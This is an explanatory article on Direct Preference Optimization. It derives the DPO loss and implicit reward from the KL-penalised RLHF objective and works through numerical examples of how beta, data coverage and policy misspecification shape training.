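# Direct Preference Optimization: the implicit reward and the choice of beta

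## What DPO does and the problem it was made to solve

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Developers had previously fitted a separate reward model to such comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that a single classification loss on preference pairs could replace both stages.

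DPO still assigns a reward to every response, but the reward is implicit, calculated by comparing the response's probability under the trained model with its probability under a frozen earlier model. A coefficient called beta, often set to 0.1 by default, converts that comparison into a reward and controls how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. Both the reward and beta come from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and are hard to understand without it.

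### Language models as distributions over responses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates a response by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. The DPO literature calls the language model under training the "policy", which is the reinforcement learning term for a distribution over actions.

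Write π(y | x) for the probability that policy π gives to response y after prompt x. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so for a response with tokens y₁ to yₙ:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, its probability is 0.01 and its log-probability is about −4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so it becomes more negative as the response gets longer. Two hundred tokens at 0.5 each give about −139 nats, a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰.

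Numbers of that size are of little use alone. RLHF and DPO both compare two models on the same response by subtracting its log-probability under a fixed reference model from its log-probability under the policy. This difference is called the log-ratio. A log-ratio of 0 means the two models give the response the same probability, and a log-ratio of 2.3 means the policy makes it about ten times as likely as the reference model does.

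### RLHF as it stood in 2023

A pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering questions well. In 2023, the usual solution was a three-stage training process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had made this process standard with InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Human contractors wrote example responses, and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them by maximising the sum of token log-probabilities given above, using a dataset of about 13,000 prompts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already described the limits of imitation. The loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and it rewards copying poor demonstrations as well as good ones. Comparisons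 are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, since a person who could not write an excellent answer may still recognise the better of two.

The second stage fits a reward model to comparisons between responses. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward r(x, y).

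Fitting that number to comparisons requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking by paired comparison:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The logistic function σ turns the gap between two responses' rewards into the probability that the first is preferred. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so preference data can never determine the absolute level of a reward. Training minimises −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1.

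The resulting reward model is a usable but imperfect stand-in for human judgement. In a cross-validation test, Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and those of held-out labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

In the third stage, the policy generates responses to new prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each response. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO) at the time, then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely.

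### The objective and the reason for its penalty

The third stage does not maximise reward alone. Its objective is:

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E denotes an average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y sampled from the policy, and the first term is therefore the average reward the policy earns. The reference model π_ref is normally a frozen copy of the SFT model, which is also where the policy starts. The second term is a penalty for moving away from it, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and averaged over the same prompts:

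KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)], with y sampled from π

This is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. People often call it a distance, although swapping the two models generally changes its value.

Beta sets how heavily the KL penalty counts against the reward. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 50%. Shifting the policy to 90% and 10% raises the average reward from 0.5 to 0.9, at a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. With beta at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, and the objective rises from 0.5 to 0.86. With beta at 1, it rises only to 0.53. With beta at 5, the penalty is 1.84, far more than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the shift lowers the objective.

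Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, so a policy that drifts far from those responses can get high scores for poor text. The penalty also preserves diversity, since a policy that maximised only reward could collapse to a single high-scoring answer for each prompt.

Stiennon and colleagues found direct evidence for the first reason. They trained a range of summarisation policies against one reward model, varying the KL coefficient, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, and eventually the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that people liked less. The experiment used an early version of their reward model, so quality probably peaks at a different point in other systems.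 The pattern itself is more robust, since they also found it when they optimised ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap between summaries.

The third stage also caused most of the engineering difficulty. Text consists of discrete tokens, so gradients can't flow from the reward back through a sampled response to the policy's parameters. PPO instead samples many responses, scores them and uses the scores to estimate how to update the parameters. A typical run needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value network, which estimates the expected reward. Stiennon and colleagues used about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune a 6.7-billion-parameter model this way. Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training that when the DPO paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most supposedly aligned open models had been through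 SFT only.

### What DPO removes and what it keeps

DPO starts from the same objective. The policy that maximises it has a closed-form expression in terms of the reward, the reference model and beta. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged that expression to write the reward as beta times the log-ratio of the response, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards, so the constant cancels. DPO can therefore fit the policy directly to the preference data, much as one would fit a reward model.

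DPO removes the separate reward model, the value function, the sampling of responses during training and the reinforcement learning loop. Training then looks like ordinary supervised training of a classifier. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, writes that DPO is far simpler to implement, takes far less compute and achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance. That figure is a practitioner's rule of thumb rather than a measured result.

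DPO keeps the preference pairs, the frozen reference model, beta, the Bradley–Terry assumption, and usually a preceding SFT stage. Training no longer computes a separate KL penalty, but the penalty still has influence through the reference model's probabilities and beta.

DPO does not sample responses from the policy during training, although the KL divergence in the RLHF objective is an average over such responses. Its equivalence with RLHF holds for the ideal solution, but an actual run uses a finite set of pairs, often generated by other models, and gets no direct signal about responses outside that set. In his lecture, Lambert gives this dependence on the coverage of a fixed dataset as a reason for DPO's slightly lower performance ceiling.

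### The procedure in outline

A DPO run involves the following steps.

1. Take an SFT model as the starting policy and keep a frozen copy as the reference model. If the SFT model that produced the preference data is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses and use that as the reference, which reduces the mismatch between reference and data.
2. Obtain preference pairs. The original outline samples two responses per prompt from the reference model and asks people which is better. Many current datasets use AI-generated preferences instead. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, gives the example of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose developers took chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and rejected ones from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion.
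3. Compute the reference model's log-probability for every response once, and store the results. The reference model then need not sit in memory during training, which cuts peak memory use by about half.
4. Choose beta and a learning rate. Lambert's chapter attributes part of the delay before DPO caught on to the time people took to discover that it needs surprisingly low learning rates.
5. For each batch, compute the policy's log-probabilities for both responses and subtract the stored reference values. This gives two log-ratios. Multiply the chosen one minus the rejected one by beta, apply the loss −log σ, and update the policy. The core of this step takes about four lines of code.
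6. Sample responses from the finished model and compare them with those of the SFT model. The loss measures only how well the policy separates the pairs in the dataset, and says little about what it will write.

### DPO's place in 2026

DPO is no longer central to post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe open recipes from 2024 that ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs tests on code. DeepSeek R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage in 2025, and several 2026 recipes train many specialist models and merge them into one. In *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, an Interconnects podcast from June 2026, Timbers says that DPO began to disappear from the leading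 recipes with R1, as developers moved preferences into the reward of the reinforcement learning stage. He suspects that some such changes owe more to fashion than to careful experiments. Simpler pipelines still use DPO, often to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, when a 7-billion-parameter model was trained with 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, starting from the DPO version gave better overall results than starting from the SFT version. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, also uses SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning for a web agent, and *WildTrace* (2026) lists these three as the typical components of a modern recipe. Lambert says in his lecture that DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one.

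## Deriving the DPO loss and its implicit reward

The derivation of the DPO loss starts from a formula for the best policy under the KL-penalised objective.

### The best policy for a given reward

Fix a prompt x and take any reward function r. The policy that maximises the objective is:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β), summed over every possible response y

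The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The products no longer sum to one, so the formula divides each by their total, Z(x), known as the partition function.

To see why this policy is the best one, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

For one prompt, the objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from π. Substituting the expression for r makes the reference probabilities cancel, which leaves:

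β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. Therefore π* is the optimal policy, and the objective's maximum is β log Z(x).

Rafailov and colleagues credit this solution to earlier reinforcement learning research, some of it from 2007. The solution is hard to use because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴⁰ different sequences of 200 tokens. Their new step was to use the formula in reverse, expressing the reward in terms of the policy, in a setting where Z(x) cancels.

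### From the reward to the loss

Suppose that some true reward r* generated the preference labels through the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is then σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)). Now replace each reward with its expression in terms of the optimal policy. Both expressions contain β log Z(x), with the same value, because both responses answer the same prompt. The subtraction removes it:

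P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β log [π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β log [π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)])

The right-hand side contains only two language models, and the reference model is already available. DPO puts a trainable policy π_θ in the place of π*, where θ stands for the model's parameters, and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. Maximising a likelihood is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, so with y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, the loss is:

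L(θ) = −E[log σ(β log [π_θ(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)])]

Here E is an average over the preference pairs in the dataset. The two terms inside σ are the implicit rewards of the two responses. For any response, the implicit reward is:

r̂(x, y) = β · [log π_θ(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)]

The reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(reward margin). This is the loss RLHF uses to fit a reward model, with the implicit reward r̂ replacing the output of a separate network.

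Suppose the chosen response has a log-probability of −118 under the policy and −120 under the reference model, and the rejected response has −135 under the policy and −132 under the reference model. The log-ratios are 2 and −3, so their margin is 5. With beta at 0.1, the reward margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47. Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward is 0 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

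Rafailov and colleagues print the loss as a short PyTorch function. With the variables renamed, it is:

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def dpo_loss(policy, ref, chosen, rejected, beta):
    # policy, ref: log-probability of each whole response
    # chosen, rejected: positions of each pair's two responses
    policy_gap = policy[chosen] - policy[rejected]
    ref_gap = ref[chosen] - ref[rejected]
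    loss = -F.logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - ref_gap))
    reward = beta * (policy - ref).detach()
    return loss, reward
```

The code subtracts in a different order from the formula but gets the same log-ratio margin. It takes the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities under each model, then subtracts one gap from the other. The last line of arithmetic computes the implicit rewards for monitoring, and `detach` keeps them out of the gradient calculation.

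### The gradient

The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient of the loss is:

∇L = −β · E[σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) · (∇ log π_θ(y_c | x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_r | x))]

The difference of gradients that ends the expression points towards a higher log-probability for the chosen response and a lower one for the rejected response. The factor σ(r̂(x, y_r) − r̂(x, y_c)) weights each pair by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong label. A pair with a reward margin of −2 gets a weight of 0.88, a pair at 0 gets 0.5, and a pair at +2 gets 0.12, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weight could make the language model degenerate. Beta appears both in front of the expression and inside the weight,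 so doubling it does not simply double the gradient.

The gradient formula in Section 4 of the original paper is correct, but the version at the end of Appendix A.4 swaps the two terms inside the logistic function. With the terms swapped, a pair with a margin of +2 would get a weight of 0.88, and training would give the most weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. Lambert derives the gradient step by step and arrives at the Section 4 version. The misprint does not affect the paper's code, because PyTorch computes the gradient from the loss.

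### A case with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. Z(x) is then easy to compute.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward), beta 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Optimal probability, beta 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Implicit reward, beta 1 | −1.03 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
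| Optimal probability, beta 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9999 |
| Implicit reward, beta 0.1 | −1.84 | −0.84 | 0.16 |

When beta is 1, the three products sum to Z(x) = 2.79. The logarithm of Z(x) is 1.03, so each implicit reward is the true reward minus 1.03. The optimal policy favours C but still produces A about one time in six.

With beta at 0.1, the exponential factors are 1 for A, about 22,000 for B and about 485 million for C. C gets more than 99.9% of the probability, although it was the least likely of the three under the reference model. The implicit rewards are now the true rewards minus 1.84.

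The gaps between the implicit rewards are the same at both settings of beta. C's reward is 2 higher than A's, which corresponds to an 88% chance that a person prefers C to A. But the policy has to move further to produce the same gap when beta is smaller. A reward gap of 1 requires a log-ratio margin of 1 nat when beta is 1 and 10 nats when beta is 0.1.

DPO has to infer the true rewards from labels. If many people compare the three responses, C beats B in 73% of comparisons, B beats A in 73%, and C beats A in 88%. For a pair whose first response wins with probability p, the average loss is lowest when the reward margin equals the log-odds of winning, log [p / (1 − p)]. *Mind the Gap* (2026) sets out this standard result and shows that, with Bradley–Terry labels, minimising the loss recovers the true reward differences. Here the log-odds are 1, 1 and 2. The optimal policy in the table is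 the only set of probabilities that has these margins and sums to one.

The recovery requires the weaker response to win sometimes. If C won every comparison, a larger margin would always lower the loss, so no finite margin would minimize it.

### Equivalent rewards and the paper's subtitle

The paper's subtitle is *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. To make that claim precise, Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For the prompt above, the rewards (0, 1, 2), (5, 6, 7) and (−1.03, −0.03, 0.97) belong to the same equivalence class. Rafailov and colleagues then prove four results.

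- Lemma 1: equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities, since f(x) cancels.
- Lemma 2: equivalent rewards give the same optimal policy. Adding f(x) multiplies every term exp(r/β) by exp(f(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same amount, so the ratio is unchanged.
- Theorem 1: every class contains a reward that has the form β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for some policy π. To find it, take any reward in the class and subtract β log Z(x).
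- Proposition 1: every class contains only one such reward. If two of them differed by f(x), one policy would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Both sets of probabilities must sum to one, so f(x) must be 0.

All rewards in a class lead to the same policy (Lemma 2), so it does not matter which one DPO recovers. Theorem 1 and Proposition 1 together show that, for a fixed reference model and beta, each class corresponds to exactly one policy. Restricting the reward to DPO's form does not exclude any pattern of preferences the Bradley–Terry model could express.

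The pairing also explains why DPO needs no reinforcement learning stage. For the implicit reward of a policy π, Z(x) equals 1, and the formula for the best policy returns π itself. Any policy is therefore optimal for its own implicit reward, so fitting the reward also finds the best policy for it.

A badly trained policy also has an implicit reward, but that reward describes bad preferences, so the subtitle doesn't imply that the implicit reward is accurate. A language model doesn't have an implicit reward by itself, because the calculation needs a reference model and a value of beta. For example, if we compute the implicit rewards for the policy in the table with probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, using a beta of 0.1 instead of 1, they shrink to −0.10, 0.00 and 0.10, and the predicted chance that C beats A falls from 88% to 55%.

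Implicit rewards are also not comparable across prompts. Suppose the three responses to a second prompt have the same reference probabilities as before but true rewards of 5, 6 and 7. By Lemma 2, the optimal probabilities are the same as for the first prompt, and so are the implicit rewards. Ranking by implicit reward therefore puts response C to the first prompt (0.97) above the worst response to the second (−1.03), even though their true rewards are 2 and 5.

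The missing information is β log Z(x), which is 5 higher for the second prompt and which no one can compute exactly for a real language model. Rafailov and colleagues interpret it as a value function for the prompt. PPO usually needs an estimate of such a value function, because its gradient estimates could otherwise be very noisy. The implicit reward already has this term subtracted. In *LatentCP-DPO*, a method for handling uncertainty in preference data, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) accept that only relative rewards exist and centre the rewards of each prompt's responses at zero.

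### Support and coverage

The formula for the optimal policy requires a finite Z(x) and a reference model that gives every response a positive probability, as Liu and colleagues state. Language models usually formally meet the probability condition, because the softmax in their output layer gives every token some probability, but that probability can be too small to help. Suppose the reference model gave A 60%, B 40% and C one chance in a million, with the same true rewards as before. The optimal policy would produce C about four times in a million with beta at 1, and about 5% of the time with beta at 0.1.

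The policy DPO learns depends on the dataset as well as the reference model. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that eliminating Z(x) leaves the best policy undefined when the data impose too few constraints. In the three-response case, if the dataset compares only B with C, the loss fixes C's probability at 1.81 times B's (with beta at 1) and places no constraint on A. The optimal policy satisfies this, with an average true reward of 1.35, but so does a policy that produces A 90% of the time, B 3.6% and C 6.4%, with an average of 0.16. The two policies have identical DPO losses, although the first is much better than the reference model, which averages 0.70, and the second is much worse.

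A separate reward model fitted to the same comparisons would also have to extrapolate A's reward, but RLHF would still apply the KL penalty to A, and DPO has no term that does this. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes the same problem for high-reward responses: if the comparisons contain none, the loss has no explicit gradient signal to make them more likely.

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) gives theoretical support for the idea that DPO needs broader data than RLHF. For a simple family of policies, its guarantee for RLHF requires data that cover the responses favoured by a single good policy. Its guarantee for standard DPO requires this coverage for every policy in the family, because DPO does not account for uncertainty about rewards.

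### Labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model makes the testable prediction that log-odds add. If C beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats A in 73%, C must beat A in 88%. The model can't represent a group of people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With such labels, the DPO loss can still have a minimum, but the margins at that minimum are a compromise between conflicting comparisons.

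The usual loss relies on this assumption, but the implicit reward does not depend on it. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a loss for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of several responses, and Z(x) cancels there too. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with preference models that allow a "no preference" label.

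In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that DPO matches RLHF only under the further assumption that the optimal RLHF policy gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. This assumption can fail because the optimal policy's gap in log-probability between two responses is the reference model's gap plus the reward gap divided by beta. If the reference model strongly favours the rejected response, the optimal policy may favour it too. This happens in the three-response case with beta at 5, where the optimal probabilities are 0.43 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.26 for C, so A remains the most likely response even though it is the worst. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO optimises a different objective in such cases, since its loss on a pair keeps falling as the chosen response's probability rises relative to the rejected one's.

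The conclusion does not follow if the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, which Yang and colleagues assume elsewhere in the paper. Under that model, the weaker response wins some comparisons, and the average loss is lowest when the reward margin equals the true reward gap. With beta at 5, this gives probabilities of 0.43, 0.31 and 0.26, the same as the RLHF optimum. If the same response always wins, the best margin is infinite whether or not their condition holds. Yang and colleagues concede in their appendix that the substitution into the Bradley–Terry model is valid in every case.

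They report that 45.5% of preference pairs violate their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1. This figure is hard to interpret because the reward scores were probably not on the scale that the derivation requires. The reward gap divided by beta averaged only 0.20 nats, which implies a reward gap of 0.02. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the chosen response wins just 50.5% of the time. The reference model's log-probability gaps had a standard deviation of 46.69 nats, so the violating pairs are mostly those where the reference model gave the chosen response the lower probability.

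The paper's practical warning is sounder. DPO measures improvement relative to the reference model, so the loss on a pair can fall while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. Yang and colleagues deliberately trained poor reference models on rejected responses. DPO starting from these models achieved length-adjusted win rates of 15–17% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a baseline's. Their modified loss, which adds a margin, achieved 24–28%.

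### Policies that cannot represent the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimal policy for what they call a general non-parametric policy class, meaning the policy can be any distribution over responses. A real language model has a fixed number of parameters and can represent only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) examines how this limit affects DPO's equivalence with RLHF.

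A model can represent only a limited set of policies, and each has an implicit reward, so the set of implicit rewards is limited too. If none of them is equivalent to the true reward, no choice of parameters reproduces all the preference probabilities. Statisticians call this misspecification. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then selects the available reward whose predicted preference probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often it appears in the data.

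If the model being trained can represent the true reward as its implicit reward, it can fit every pair perfectly, so the weighting of the pairs does not matter. Otherwise, the mix of comparisons in the dataset affects which policy DPO selects, even with unlimited, correctly generated labels and perfect optimisation.

In their example, the best, middle and worst of three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best response, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst. Any change in θ that makes the middle response more likely makes the best response less likely.

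Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. People prefer the middle one, so DPO raises θ to fit their choices. With beta at 1, θ ends up near 1, and the probabilities are about 0.09 for best, 0.67 for middle and 0.24 for worst. The average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.85, and the middle response is now more likely than the best one. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ. It could not have produced a lower average reward than the reference model, because it can always keep the reference policy.

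The example proves that the failure is possible, but it relies on lopsided data. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, the DPO loss moves θ in the wrong direction only when comparisons of middle with worst outnumber each of them by more than about 3.6 to one. Sampling pairs from the reference model, as in the original DPO outline, would make all three kinds equally common and move θ in the right direction. Datasets assembled from other models' responses don't guarantee this balance.

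Much of the paper's further analysis treats the policy as approximately linear in its parameters near the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues justify this approximation only when beta is large enough to keep the policy close to its starting point, and the usual value of 0.1 may be well below that. The result about the closest available reward does not need the approximation, and neither does the three-response example, where the reversal occurs at any positive beta.

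Their proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the training data. A penalty steers the offsets towards directions that, in the linear approximation, leave the RLHF solution unchanged. The offsets can then absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated responses, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO also did significantly better when they trained only the last layer or a small adapter, as the theory predicts. These results fit the diagnosis but don't prove it, because two extra variables per preference pair could help for other reasons, such as absorbing noisy labels.

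DPO and RLHF can diverge when the policy is too limited, but also when RLHF's reward model is too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out the possible cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimisation. They score each final policy by the KL-penalised objective under the true reward.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the policy represent the optimum? | Comparison |
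|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Equal, and both optimal |
| Yes | No | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| No | No | Either can win; equal if both can express the same rewards |

Shi and colleagues tested the cases with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using a version of DPO that samples new responses during training. RLHF did better when they froze half of the policy's layers, and DPO did better when they restricted the reward model instead. Both results match the table, though the models were small by current standards.

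It is unclear which row best describes large language models. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while the policy has to reflect, at every token, how good the possible continuations are. In one constructed example, DPO therefore needs far more preference data than a reward model to learn the same reward. But policies are often much larger than reward models. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion.

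The misspecification argument does not contradict Theorem 1, which concerns reward functions and probability distributions whether or not a particular network can represent them. A DPO-trained policy is also still optimal for its own implicit reward. But when the policy class is limited, that reward is not guaranteed to be equivalent to the one that generated the labels, even with perfect data. Neither Gopalan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues measure how much the two rewards differ in a large model trained with beta at 0.1.

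## What beta changes during training

Beta appears twice in the gradient of the DPO loss. As a multiplier in front, it scales each update. Inside the logistic function, it determines how far apart the two log-ratios must move before a pair stops contributing much to training. A very small beta therefore makes each update smaller but keeps a pair contributing until its log-ratios are further apart.

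### One pair at four settings

Suppose that, partway through training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −118 under the policy and −120 under the reference model. The rejected response has −139 under the policy and −134 under the reference model. The log-ratios are +2 and −5, so the log-ratio margin is 7 nats. Compared with the reference model, the policy makes the chosen response about 7 times as likely and the rejected response about 1/150 as likely.

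The table shows how the loss treats this pair at four values of beta. The gradient weight here is beta times σ(−reward margin), not the logistic factor alone. It measures how strongly the pair pushes up its own log-ratio margin.

| Beta | Reward margin | Loss | Gradient weight now | Gradient weight at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.0048 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
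| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.220 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.25 |

The policy is the same in every row, yet the loss is 22 times higher in the first row than in the last. A lower loss at a higher beta therefore doesn't indicate a better model.

For a fixed log-ratio margin, the gradient weight rises and then falls as beta increases. The weight is beta times a logistic factor, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the reward margin grows. If the log-ratio margin is 7, the weight is largest when beta is about 0.18. With beta at 0.01, the logistic factor is still 0.48, but multiplying it by such a small beta makes the weight tiny. With beta at 0.5, the multiplier is 50 times larger, but the reward margin is 3.5 and the logistic factor has dropped to 0.03.

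### The margin that the labels call for

If annotators prefer one response to another 75% of the time, the target for the reward margin is the log-odds of that preference, ln 3 or about 1.1. Dividing by beta gives the target for the log-ratio margin:

| Beta | Target log-ratio margin |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 110 nats |
| 0.1 | 11 nats |
| 0.2 | 5.5 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.2 nats |

A small beta therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model. If the chosen and rejected responses are 200 tokens each and contribute equally to an 11-nat margin, each token of the chosen response becomes about 3% more likely on average. With a 110-nat margin, the increase is about 32%.

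The worked pair has a margin of 7 nats, which is below the target at the two lower beta settings and above it at the two higher ones. With 75% of labels favoring the same response, the average push on the margin is beta × (0.75 − σ(reward margin)). At beta = 0.1 the push is +0.008, so training keeps widening the margin. At beta = 0.2 it is −0.010, so training narrows the margin, because the minority labels now have the larger combined effect.

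Most preference datasets label each pair only once, so the opposing 25% never appears for that pair. Opposite labels on similar pairs can still limit the margin, since all pairs share parameters, but they don't guarantee that a run will stop at the target.

The target also depends on how decisive the annotators are. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) adds a noise scale s to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the preference probability is σ(reward gap / s). The DPO coefficient, beta, then equals the KL coefficient divided by s. A KL coefficient of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 produces the same loss as a KL coefficient of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2, so it is impossible to tell from preference data which pair is correct. The usual derivation sets s to 1, and without that convention a beta of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular strength of KL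 penalty.

How far a DPO run moves from the reference model depends on the amount of training as well as on beta. Practitioners often treat beta as a direct control on this distance. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the KL distance in DPO as static and set explicitly by beta, because DPO steps towards the exact solution for that value. This describes the ideal solution well, but it only partly matches actual runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared seven values of beta for DPO and two related losses, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and found a clear relationship between beta and the KL divergence at the end of training. In runs with a loose constraint, however, the divergence kept rising after the first quarter of the epoch, while performance fell.

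### Beta as a multiplier on the gradient

Kruzhilov focuses mainly on the beta that multiplies the logistic factor in the gradient. At the start of training, every log-ratio margin is 0, so the logistic factor is one half and the gradient weight of every pair is beta / 2.

Kruzhilov measured the initial gradient on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using human preferences from the HelpSteer3 dataset. The gradient's average size was proportional to beta to within about 2% for values of beta from 0.0005 to 0.01.

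This experiment used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the parameters, so a gradient one tenth the size produces a step one tenth the size. Lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore puts the target ten times further away and makes the first steps towards it ten times smaller. If training continued at its initial speed, it would need about a hundred times as many steps to get there.

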